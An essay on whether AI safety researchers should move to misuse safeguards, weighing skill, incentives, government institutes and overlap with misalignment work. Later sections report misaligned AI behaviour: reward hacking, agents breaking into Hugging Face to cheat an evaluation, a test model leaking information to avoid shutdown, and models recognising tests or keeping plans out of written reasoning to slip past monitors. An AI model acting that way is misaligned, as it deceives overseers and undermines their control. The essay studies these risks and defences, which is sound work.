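People who object to leaving misuse to other institutions often say that only AI developers and machine learning researchers can build the defences. They could mean that nobody else has the skill, the access to weights, training data or user traffic, or the authority to deploy a safeguard. People take years to learn a skill, but a company can grant access by contract, and a government can require a safeguard by law. Only a shortage of skill is a direct reason for misalignment researchers to switch to working on misuse.

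Even when few people have the skills to build a safeguard, a researcher who switches to it adds little if companies would have hired someone to build it anyway.

### Skill, access and authority

| Safeguard | Only machine learning experts have the skill? | Only developers have the access? | Only developers can install it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes: someone has to design and run the fine-tuning | Yes: it changes the model's weights | Yes: the developer chooses which version to release |
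| Classifiers and probes | Partly: biologists can help write the rules | Partly: outsiders can train a text classifier but not a probe | Yes: they run alongside the hosted model |
| Account monitoring | Partly: investigators review what the monitors flag | Yes: only the developer sees the traffic | Yes: only the developer can ban a user |
| Unlearning and tamper resistance | Yes: it is an unsolved research problem | No: anyone can experiment on open-weight models | Yes: it has to happen before release |
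| Pretraining data filtering | Partly: a word search can do much of the work | Partly: public text is enough for research | Yes: it comes before the main training run |
| Text watermarks | Partly: companies can adapt published designs | No: researchers can test them on open-weight models | Yes: the key has to influence each word |
| DNA order screening | Partly: only function prediction needs it | No: the relevant design tools are open source | No: DNA suppliers install it |
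| Finding and patching software flaws | Partly: security engineers can use existing models | Partly: some defenders get the strongest models early | No: the software's users install patches |

The claim about authority holds for six of the eight safeguards, while the claims about skill and access each hold fully for only two. But authority matters least in deciding where a researcher should work, because a developer can install safeguards that others invented, as Anthropic did when it adapted Google's text watermark.

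*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, shows a similar pattern. It groups developers' work into five practices at three levels. At the model level, developers filter pretraining data and train the finished model to behave differently. At the deployment level, they monitor use and control access. At the governance level, they evaluate models before release, which helps them decide on release conditions and design the other safeguards. Outsiders have the clearest role in evaluation, since a tester needs the developer's permission but doesn't need to change the model or run its service.

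### What outsiders have already built

The work on data filtering is the best evidence against the claim about skill. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on data filtering, had ten authors, none of whom listed an AI company as their affiliation. Three were at EleutherAI, a non-profit, and seven were at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, with two of the seven also at Oxford. EleutherAI had its own reason to do the work, since it wants ways to manage the risks of open-weight models, as O'Brien and colleagues explain on its blog. Most of the inventors of Tampering Attack Resistance also worked at universities and non-profits.

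These groups' filtered models were far smaller than a leading model, and few organisations outside the largest companies could pay to repeat the experiment at full size.

The UK institute can also break companies' safeguards. Its testers got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and they have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. They pass their findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. Breaking a safeguard is easier than building one, but the team has also published research on defending services that let customers fine-tune hosted models.

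So people outside AI companies clearly have the skill, but they may not be a separate group from misalignment researchers. The AI Security Institute recruits from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it runs its own research on misalignment. In a job notice for its Misuse Red Team (deadline 30 September 2026), it asked for research experience with large language models and listed alignment experience as an advantage. If a researcher who would have studied misalignment takes this job, misalignment research loses as much as if they had joined a company's safeguards team. The institute is partly made up of technical safety researchers, which weakens the common argument that government institutions can substitute for them.

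### Two government institutes

The UK institute's American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both organizations test leading models and depend on developers' cooperation, but they differ greatly in size.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | £66 million (about $88 million) | $10 million, plus a temporary loan |
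| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK total |
| Top advertised pay for technical staff | £145,000 (about $195,000) | $195,200 |
| Recruitment in September 2026 | Hiring for its misuse team | None of its six teams hiring |
| Nationality | Can consider any | US citizens only |

The British funding and staff figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, in the AI policy publication Transformer, is the source for the staff comparison, and it also says that the UK institute has almost six times as much money. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, instead puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one. The loan probably explains the difference. According to IFP, the centre had $10 million from Congress for the 2026 financial year and a $10 million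 loan spread over 2025 and 2026, or about $15 million for the year. The 2026 financial year ended in September, so the $10 million from Congress is now the better guide.

IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the centre about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that price, $10 million pays for about 28 people and leaves nothing for computing. IFP thinks the centre would need $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, close to what the UK institute already receives. A more limited version would cost $26 million, and the White House has requested $27 million for 2027.

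The British case suggests that a government can recruit capable people without matching AI companies' pay, even though pay is a common explanation for governments' lack of AI expertise. US federal salaries reach about $250,000 at most, which America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* describes as a fraction of what companies pay even average AI specialists. The British institute's top salary is almost the same as that of the US centre, which advertised a technical post at $120,579 to $195,200 in December 2025, according to records from NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Yet many of the British institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars, according to The New York Times. The same salary is less attractive near the AI companies of San Francisco, though.

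The UK government also adjusted its rules to add a technical allowance to ordinary civil service pay. At the top salary, the allowance is £70,395, nearly half of the total. Other governments could copy this fairly easily.

The American centre's more immediate problem seems to be a lack of money and stability. NIST cited "a severe shortage of candidates" in an earlier notice for the centre's agent security team, but on 30 September 2026 NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring. The White House removed one director after four days in April, his successor resigned within months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

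The US centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of model safety. Transformer reported that the administration had ordered it to stop, and Senator Ted Budd asked about reports of such an order in a June letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Without those assessments, the centre's skill is hard to judge. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the US centre, but the centre may have found some that nobody disclosed. It employs some of Washington's strongest technical people, including Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning its models. His employment there is another example of a government drawing its expertise from misalignment research.

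Even the UK institute has limited access. It tests models before release and says companies give it privileged access to their development approaches, but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how leading models are trained. Both statements could be true if companies explain their safeguards but keep their training methods secret. The institute could then test a data filter's effects, but it couldn't check what the filter had missed or design a better one for that company's data.

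### How many people already do this work?

The equivalent of roughly 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, an estimate based on the staff pages and research output of 67 active organisations. If the 21% yearly growth found in the same data continued, the number would be about 730 in 2026.

The count is rough because it mainly covers teams that work on safety full-time, leaving out people elsewhere in a company who do so occasionally. The estimates for earlier years have also risen with each revision, partly because later versions include more organisations. One reader inferred from those revisions that the true numbers are 50% to 100% higher than the estimates, which would put the 2025 figure between 900 and 1,200.

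*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of more than 100 full-time people worked on safeguards that run while a model is in use, such as classifiers and monitors. Many of them probably worked at Anthropic, whose first paper on constitutional classifiers has 43 authors, although some of those authors must have spent most of their time on other things.

This second estimate covers only defences added around a running model, so it leaves out people who work on misuse through data filtering, unlearning, watermarks or DNA screening. But it includes work on stopping outsiders from hijacking a user's AI agent, and on blocking harmful behaviour that no user asked for, which is closer to misalignment.

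Dividing the estimated 100 people who build this kind of safeguard by the estimated 600 technical safety workers gives a share of about a sixth, but the two estimates come from different lists. A company engineer who keeps a classifier running may be counted in the 100 but not in the 600. If there are really 1,200 technical safety workers, the share falls to about a twelfth.

Safeguards for hosted models are therefore less neglected than DNA screening, which has fewer than 50 full-time workers worldwide. One more person would add more than 2% to that workforce, but less than 1% to the more than 100 people working on safeguards for hosted models. The proportional increase would be smaller still in misalignment research as a whole, which has more people than either. But comparing headcounts isn't enough to decide where another person is most needed, because larger or harder problems need more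 people. It also matters how many suitable people could join, since companies can quickly expand the group working on safeguards if such workers are easy to find.

### Who could be hired instead?

In 2025, Anthropic posted a recruitment notice looking for people with a strong background in machine learning, in either applied work or research. The notice, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, says "No specific safety experience needed". The company wanted people at several levels of seniority, including managers.

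Many more people could build these safeguards than work in AI safety. Banks train models to recognise stolen cards, and email companies train them to recognise spam. Engineers who do this already know how to deal with rare offences, adversaries who adapt, and customers who complain about false alarms. They would need to learn how language models work and get advice from biologists, but they wouldn't need a background in misalignment.

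Such engineers change the invented example of comparative advantage. In that example, the technical researcher could produce 8 units of misuse reduction a year by giving up 10 units of misalignment progress, and the security analyst could not build classifiers. Now suppose a fraud engineer could build classifiers worth 5 units a year and would never have worked on misalignment. Two such engineers would produce 10 units, more than the researcher's 8, with no loss of misalignment progress. Society would lose some fraud detection, but banks can hire replacements. If a company is willing to pay for the engineers, the safety researcher is no longer the only person who could build the classifiers.

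The post describes only one kind of job, though. Anthropic called the work "a hard modeling task" and advertised it on a forum that many safety researchers read, so it may have hired some of them anyway. The UK institute's notice suggests that a red team needs more specialised people, since the institute asked for a record of publications at leading machine learning conferences or in journals, as well as the research experience with language models. The argument from a large pool of candidates is therefore stronger for building and running classifiers than for inventing new defences or testing other people's.

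### Why companies build safeguards

Companies do build basic safeguards without pressure from outside researchers. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and then trained it again to be less harmful. Someone who tested the version in between found that it tried to satisfy any request, however terrible. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version, which would have frightened customers, attracted lawsuits and embarrassed the company.

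A company can also improve its reputation by being open about misuse. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel welcomed the transparency of Anthropic's report on scientists using Claude for worrying research, and was encouraged that the company had detected and disrupted the activity in each case. But he had to rely on Anthropic's own account, because only Anthropic could see the traffic. One of the banned operators was also back within days. Companies have the strongest reason to improve the parts of a safeguard that outsiders can see.

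The main limit on these incentives is that most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. The disaster would cost the company $1 billion and everyone else $99 billion. The safeguard would save the company an average of $10 million a year (1% of $1 billion), so the company would lose money by installing it. Society as a whole would save an average of $1 billion a year, 50 times what the safeguard costs.

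A company with more to lose would choose differently. According to The New York Times, Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion. If the disaster would destroy a company of that size, the same safeguard would save its owners $9 billion a year on average. A small developer worth $500 million can't lose more than that, so it would save at most $5 million a year. Liability is also a weaker threat to a developer that publishes its weights, because it may be hard to prove whose model an attacker used and who removed the safeguards.

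Developers' actions are roughly consistent with this. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have a great deal to lose, use classifiers and restrict access to some of their riskiest models. Moonshot AI aimed only to avoid extending what free models could already do. Specialised biological models, which mostly come from universities, rarely have any documented safeguards. These developers differ in many ways besides their finances, so this evidence is only suggestive.

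### Why they might not build enough

Cost was an obvious obstacle in early 2025. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Davies (2025), the head of the UK institute's safeguards team, mentioned it as a possible reason Anthropic had not yet deployed its constitutional classifiers. Anthropic released its first models with blocking classifiers three months later. If a company spends $1 billion a year running its models, the original design's 23.7% overhead would cost $237 million, while the latest design would cost less than $10 million. Research that makes a safeguard cheaper can therefore lead a company to adopt it even when an argument about public safety wouldn't.

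Wrongful refusals cost money too, because they annoy paying customers, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to rewrite the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier after it blocked too much legitimate work. A missed attack may not cost the company anything unless it leads to harm that somebody notices. Companies are therefore likely to put more effort into reducing false alarms than into catching the last few dangerous requests, even when catching those requests matters more to everyone else.

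Competition makes both problems worse. The platform behind the chikungunya research had arranged for another company's model to receive requests that Claude would refuse. A refusal would then have lost Anthropic a customer without stopping the work. For the same reason, Davies argued that safeguards have to be cheap and cause little friction, so that every developer in a competitive market can adopt them.

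Better safeguards can increase the total risk. Guest and colleagues warn of a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. For example, a new classifier might halve the risk from each user. If that persuades the company to give three times as many people access to a dangerous ability, the total risk rises by 50%. A researcher who helps build the classifier should therefore ask what the company will do once it works.

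### What the law adds

A legal duty can make a safeguard worthwhile for a company that would otherwise skip it. The best example so far is the text watermark, which OpenAI introduced for ChatGPT users only in the European Union, where the law requires it. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including when they publish the weights. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but lets them choose which safeguards to use.

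American federal policy mostly relies on cooperation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 dealt with both security and innovation in advanced AI, and in August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing leading models. The administration had not released the framework when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers also take part in CAISSI's tests by voluntary agreement, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

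In September, President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, but his administration hasn't said how it will check that they comply, according to ABC News. Six leading developers are working on the agreement with a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the government may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

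The government can still act forcefully. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later restored access. CAISI, the department's technical centre, had apparently tested the model days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its findings had little influence on the decision. The officials who made it seem to have relied on other advice. Hiring more machine learning experts wouldn't fix that by itself. Congress would also have to give the centre a defined role. One pending bill would do this and raise its budget to $20 million.

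American companies face few binding rules, so they can weaken a safeguard whenever competition makes it expensive. They might not, and large companies have good reasons to avoid a disaster. But companies' incentives are strongest for the cheapest and most visible measures, so they may not build everything society needs.

### Where outside work adds most

Guest and colleagues argue that public or charitable money should go first to work that reduces risk a lot while doing little to make AI more useful, because companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness. Otherwise the money may only replace what a company would have spent. They were writing about research on making AI systems act as their developers intend, but their argument applies equally well to misuse safeguards.

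By this rule, making a hosted model's classifier refuse fewer biologists is a poor use of charitable money, since the developer gains customers by doing it. Searching for attacks that the classifier misses and publishing methods that small developers can adopt cheaply are better uses. Small developers have less money for research and less to lose from a disaster.

Open-weight safeguards fit the rule well. A developer can't charge for a safeguard that mainly protects strangers, and its users may prefer a model without one. Someone noted in a discussion on *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the developers of open models had published little about data filtering. Moonshot has since described its own attempt, but much of the research still comes from outside these companies. The work may also fail. Davies said in 2025 that making open models hard to misuse looked much more difficult than protecting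 closed ones, and most defences researchers have tried since are easy to undo. A funder should probably pay other people to attack new defences, and favour approaches whose protection seems to grow with the size of the model, as it did when researchers combined filtering with suppression.

Independent testing is a safer investment. A company can test its own model, but it has an interest in the result, and the public can't tell a thorough test from a lenient one. Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for relying on verifiable evidence rather than faith in institutions. The need is greater now that the US centre has stopped publishing its findings.

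Testers also need to see more than a model's answers. Someone who sent dangerous questions to Claude through its public app would never have discovered that Anthropic's classifiers were switched off on its contractor platforms. In September 2026, researchers at GovAI proposed embedded assessments to give a deeper view of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. Auditors and security engineers could do much of this work if the company gave them access. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers have begun to write structured arguments for why their safeguards are good enough. These arguments would give assessors specific claims to check.

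The sums involved are modest. The AI Security Institute set up a fund that offers academics and non-profits up to £200,000 each for research on AI safety and security. One of the institute's own best-paid researchers costs about £167,000 a year including pension contributions, so the full grant pays for roughly one experienced researcher for a year. That is enough to attack a published defence or test a data filter on a small model, but not to repeat the filter test at full scale.

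## Does work on misuse also reduce the risk from misaligned AI?

A technical researcher who works on misuse gives up less progress on misalignment if their work also helps against misaligned AI. The size of this benefit, called transfer, depends on how similar the two technical problems are.

### The case that the problems overlap

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. To support this, he pairs technical problems that he thinks have much in common.

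| Work on misuse | Work on misalignment | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring what users ask for | Monitoring what AI systems do | Much of the infrastructure |
| Finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently | Finding a model that behaves well until it switches to other aims | Certain inputs cause a sudden change in behaviour |
| Stopping jailbreaks | Stopping AI systems from passing each other harmful messages | An input leads a model to do something bad |

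Monitoring is the most convincing example of misuse work that also helps with misalignment. A developer that can record millions of conversations, score them and send the worst to a reviewer already has much of the equipment it needs to monitor AI agents. Other misuse safeguards carry over less well. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually chooses a specific trigger, whereas a misaligned model might respond to any sign that nobody is watching, which is harder to reproduce in a test. Messages between copies of a model may look nothing like the jailbreaks people write, so a classifier trained on those jailbreaks could miss them.

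Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed catching bioterrorists by monitoring their accounts, expected less overlap than Ngo did. He wrote in 2024 that solutions to misuse and misalignment would probably be mostly separate in practice, with some interactions. But he agreed with Ngo about monitoring, and thought the kind he proposed would carry over well to AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned and trying to get around their safeguards.

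### One method tested on both problems

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (September 2026) measured misuse and misalignment in the same experiment. They first tried training on harmful requests that models had refused and jailbreaks that had succeeded, but the resulting defences worked poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Defences that generalise poorly to new jailbreaks are unlikely to carry over to misalignment.

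The researchers then trained on good conduct in general. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, an 84-page document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its models to have (not the list of forbidden content behind its classifiers). Some of the documents were conversations in which a person asks an AI assistant for advice on a difficult matter, and others were stories about an AI character that follows the constitution. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak. For comparison, the researchers produced a similar set of documents from a handbook on careful work that had no ethical content.

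They trained a small add-on to the model on each set and subtracted one from the other:

New weights = original weights + *α* × (changes learned from the constitution − changes learned from the handbook)

The subtraction removes what the model learned from both sets, such as a style of writing, and *α* controls the strength of what remains. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the add-on has about 426,000 parameters, or roughly 0.01% as many. The researchers also built a version that changes the model's activations instead of its weights.

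Without the subtraction, the add-ons trained on the constitution blocked about 15 percentage points more of the jailbreaks that unfold over a whole conversation. The subtraction raised this gain to about 30 points. The researchers tested for misalignment with an automated tool that looks for five kinds of bad behaviour, and with a simulation in which the model could leak embarrassing information by email to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The add-ons improved the scores on the five behaviours and almost eliminated the leaks.

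One method can therefore improve measured behaviour on both problems. But most of this transfer is from alignment to misuse. The researchers taught the model good values and found that it also resisted misuse, which doesn't show that work on misuse would reduce the risk from misaligned AI.

The better evidence that misuse work also helps with misalignment comes from refusal steering, a method included for comparison. It finds the average difference between a model's activations on harmful requests it refuses and on harmless ones it answers, then pushes the activations toward refusal. This is purely a misuse defence, but it also improved the misalignment scores. It did less to prevent leaks than the add-ons did, and less than a third as much as they did against the longer jailbreaks.

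Part of that improvement may come from the model doing less. Refusal steering and the subtracted add-ons both raised the share of harmless requests the model refused by 10 to 18 percentage points, and a model that declines more tasks has fewer chances to misbehave. The subtracted add-ons also made the model worse at coding and using software tools. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so the add-ons had not disabled it, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from better aims.

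The main results also come from a small model. In three other model families, with up to 8 billion parameters, the effects were somewhat smaller and more variable. Models of this size probably can't keep up a long deception, so the tests mostly measure how often a model behaves badly when the opportunity is obvious. Lowet and Kurzeja acknowledge that existing tests may miss more realistic misalignment, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

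### What probes can detect

Linear probes, which classify text by reading a model's activations, might also transfer from misuse to misalignment. Developers already use them to detect weapons requests, and could in principle train them to detect deception instead. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how probe performance on six subjects changes with model size and the number of labelled examples. They trained probes on 20 models, with between 32 and a million examples each.

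Four of the subjects concern misuse or attacks from outside: content that breaks a policy, harmful requests, harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and harmful instructions hidden in documents that an AI agent reads. The other two, false statements and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), are closer to misalignment.

The researchers define a probe's error as the chance that it ranks a random pair of examples, one of each kind, the wrong way round. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 0. For false statements, the errors on one family of models roughly follow two formulas:

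Lowest error = 0.15 × *N*^(−0.22)

Error = lowest error + (0.5 − lowest error) × 3,400 / (3,400 + *D*√*N*)

*N* is the model's size in billions of parameters and *D* is the number of labelled examples. Doubling the model's size reduces the lowest possible error by about 14%. With 10,000 examples, the formulas give an error of 0.14 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.08 for one with 70 billion. Formulas of the same kind fit all six subjects, though with different constants. Knowing how to build a probe for either misuse or misalignment should therefore help with the other.

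But none of the six tests involves a model with hidden aims. In the sycophancy test, the researchers wrote both sides of each conversation, and the probe only had to detect whether the claim the assistant agreed with was false. Success on this test doesn't show that the probe can detect when a model says something it "knows" to be false for its own reasons.

The main difficulty is a lack of labelled examples. Researchers can produce hundreds of thousands of harmful requests, but nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases of an advanced model secretly working against its developer. If the formulas for false statements also applied to hidden aims, 100 examples would give an error of 0.47 for the smaller model and 0.41 for the larger one, which is not much better than guessing. The formulas are only approximate with so few examples, and simpler probes need fewer, but the shortage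 would still be a problem.

Researchers can get around the shortage by deliberately training models to misbehave. Wu and Wei cite a 2024 Anthropic study in which probes detected when a backdoored model was about to defect. The result supports Ngo's comparison between backdoors and hidden aims, although a planted backdoor may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident.

Probes can also detect reward hacking, a kind of misalignment that is common enough to study directly. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score in training or a test by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this behaviour and that probes can detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Still, this is a more direct case of transfer than the sycophancy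 test, because the model itself is misbehaving.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) applied one tool to both misuse and misalignment, without training it on labelled examples. They selected individual neurons inside a model by what activates them and how they affect its output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that had been trained into a model. When the researchers examined models that had supposedly unlearned facts about hacking, they found that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. Techniques for finding backdoors may therefore also help to check misuse safeguards.

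### Monitors that translate a model's activity

A trained probe can detect only what its developers thought to look for. Some newer tools translate a model's activations into ordinary language, so they might also reveal something unexpected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two models trained together. One describes the activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. A better reconstruction requires a more informative description, but the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

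According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic wants such tools now because its interpretability team has moved from trying to understand neural networks completely towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

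The main reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are still poorly understood.

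Classifiers that read a model's text are less effective against misalignment than against misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs the model to write them down, so a classifier that reads the answers will always have something to check. A misaligned model can keep its plan out of its written reasoning and take only steps that look harmless individually. Better text classifiers will therefore do little to detect such a plan, but tools that read the model's activations might detect it.

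### Where transfer should fail

Developers usually design misuse safeguards on the assumption that the user is the adversary and that they control the model. Several of these safeguards become less effective or fail completely when the model itself is the adversary.

| Safeguard | Possible benefit against a misaligned model | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | May stop the model from helping another AI system do harm | The model may refuse only when it expects someone to notice |
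| Weapons classifiers | Can block dangerous text whoever wants it | Would miss sabotage that looks like ordinary work |
| Account bans | Little | The model has no account to ban |
| Data filtering and unlearning | Limit what the model knows how to do | Leave its aims unchanged |
| DNA screening and software patches | Close off some ways of doing harm | Leave other ways open |

A developer can ban one user and continue to serve everyone else. But all copies of a misaligned model have the same weights, so the developer may have to withdraw the product or retrain the model. Because the weights are shared, one clear case of sabotage is also evidence about every copy. As in Greenblatt's plan for misusers, even a weak monitor would probably catch at least one of many attempts if its mistakes were independent. But identical copies are especially likely to use the same trick, so a monitor that misses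 one attempt may miss the others too. Reviewers must also recognise what they have caught, which is harder if sabotage looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

Testing is also less informative for misalignment. Red-teamers can measure a weapons classifier by trying to get past it, because the classifier works the same way whether or not it is being tested. A misaligned model might behave well during a test and badly afterwards. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their translation tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which its activations indicated that it was being tested, although its answers never mentioned this. That doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour as a result, but it means that good test results can't establish that a model is aligned.

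Even if monitoring technology built for misuse works just as well against misaligned models, it achieves nothing where nobody has switched it on. Ngo points out that a misaligned model poses very different threats depending on whether it runs on an isolated server, in a product with a million users or throughout a military. Developers install misuse safeguards mainly where strangers can reach the model, and Anthropic's were missing even from its contractor platforms for 11 months. A company may see little reason to check its own engineers for bioterrorism, but a misaligned model could do a great deal of damage while it writes the company's code.

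Removing dangerous knowledge makes a misaligned model less capable in one area. A model that knows little virology would find it harder to design a pathogen, whatever its aims. But it might still be able to look up the missing facts, since filtered models can use information supplied in a prompt. It could also do harm in some other way, most obviously by hacking, and Moonshot AI's attempt to filter out hacking ability had only a small effect.

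The skill of choosing training data may be more useful for reducing misalignment than the filter itself. Lowet and Kurzeja cite research by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data improved a model's alignment. Someone who has learned to filter weapons knowledge out of pretraining data could probably help with this, although they would be adding examples of good conduct instead of removing dangerous facts.

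Defences outside the model don't depend on who is attacking. Goodfire recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. Patching a software flaw stops such agents from exploiting it, just as it stops criminals. A DNA supplier's software can likewise flag a dangerous order whether a terrorist or an AI agent placed it. These defences carry over reliably from misuse to misalignment because nobody has to work out what the attacker wants, but they cover only the particular routes that defenders have closed.

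### Can alignment make misuse easier?

Work on one problem could also make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many techniques for aligning AI probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They focus on future systems that surpass humans at virtually all intellectual work, and they call such a system aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

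They argue that alignment techniques make a would-be dictator's plans more practical by making AI systems more predictable and useful. A dictator can't carry out a long plan with a system that ignores instructions or pursues its own aims. If a misaligned system would be powerful enough to take over the world, aligning it could let its owner use it to do so.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think this follows from the meaning of "alignment". A system that gave proper weight to everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest. The risk of misuse also depends on whether the system keeps up with changes in what people want. A system with fixed aims becomes less useful to an owner who turns to crime, but it may become misaligned if its owner's legitimate wishes change. A system that always adopts its owner's latest wishes avoids that problem but is easier to misuse.

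They therefore examine two groups of techniques. The first trains models on feedback from people or other AI systems to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to a criminal, while harmlessness makes it less useful. The Anthropic researchers who introduced constitutional AI, one of these techniques, warned that it could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". The second group changes a model's behaviour by inserting particular patterns into its activations, which a developer can use to make the model more or less honest.

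The risk of misuse depends on who can apply a technique as well as what it does. Anyone can send a model a prompt, but fine-tuning requires special access or downloadable weights, and changing activations requires access to the model while it runs. Developers have this access to their own models, and so does anyone who steals the weights or can give the developers orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are therefore particularly worried about misuse by developers and by governments that might coerce them.

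### Testing the trade-off

*Constitutional Adapters* provides a partial test, because its add-ons resemble both groups of techniques. When used by a developer who wants a safe model, they reduced both misuse by users and misaligned behaviour, so the trade-off is not inevitable for users of a hosted model. But someone could use the same procedure with a document written to make the model serve a dictator, so the experiment does not resolve the concern about designers.

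Results from training on the handbook on careful work give the argument some support. Training on the handbook alone, without the constitution, made the model comply with more harmless requests but also made jailbreaks more likely to succeed. One would expect this if training a model to be a diligent worker makes it more willing to work for anyone. But fine-tuning on harmless material often weakens a model's refusals, which could also explain the result.

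The argument also depends on what would happen without the alignment research. A model with no training in helpfulness would be a poor assistant to a terrorist, but companies can't sell such a model. They will train it to be helpful anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 before making it less harmful. In practice, safety researchers are choosing between a helpful model with good values and a helpful model without them. Compared with the latter, a model that has been taught when to refuse is misused less by ordinary users.

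The trade-off seems more serious for research that makes a model obey whoever is in charge. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or shut them down. Corrigibility helps if a system turns out to have bad aims, but it also lets a corrupt chief executive or a new government replace good aims with bad ones. A system that strongly resisted misuse might refuse such changes, but if its developers had given it the wrong aims, it might also resist their attempts to correct it.

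Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a technique may be worth using even where the trade-off is real. Suppose a technique lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 4% to 2% but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1% to 2%. If the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen, the total risk falls from 5% to 4%. Nobody can estimate these numbers well yet, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their own conclusion as speculative.

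### Techniques that may avoid it

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest two kinds of technical work that might reduce the trade-off. One is work on robustness, which means keeping a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. Some misuse research already does this by making models harder to jailbreak. Robustness makes a model's existing aims harder to change without giving anyone a new way to choose them. They note that this could indirectly increase the risk from misalignment if the original aims were bad.

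The other is AI control, a field where Greenblatt expected his monitoring work to be useful too. A monitor can catch a dangerous action without giving the developer more precise command over the model. Combined with information about who is using which system, monitoring could also help prevent misuse.

However, control may not avoid the trade-off entirely. It is meant to let people get useful work from a model they don't trust, and a government planning to seize power might want exactly that. Monitors reduce this danger only if someone outside the conspiracy can see their output and act on it.

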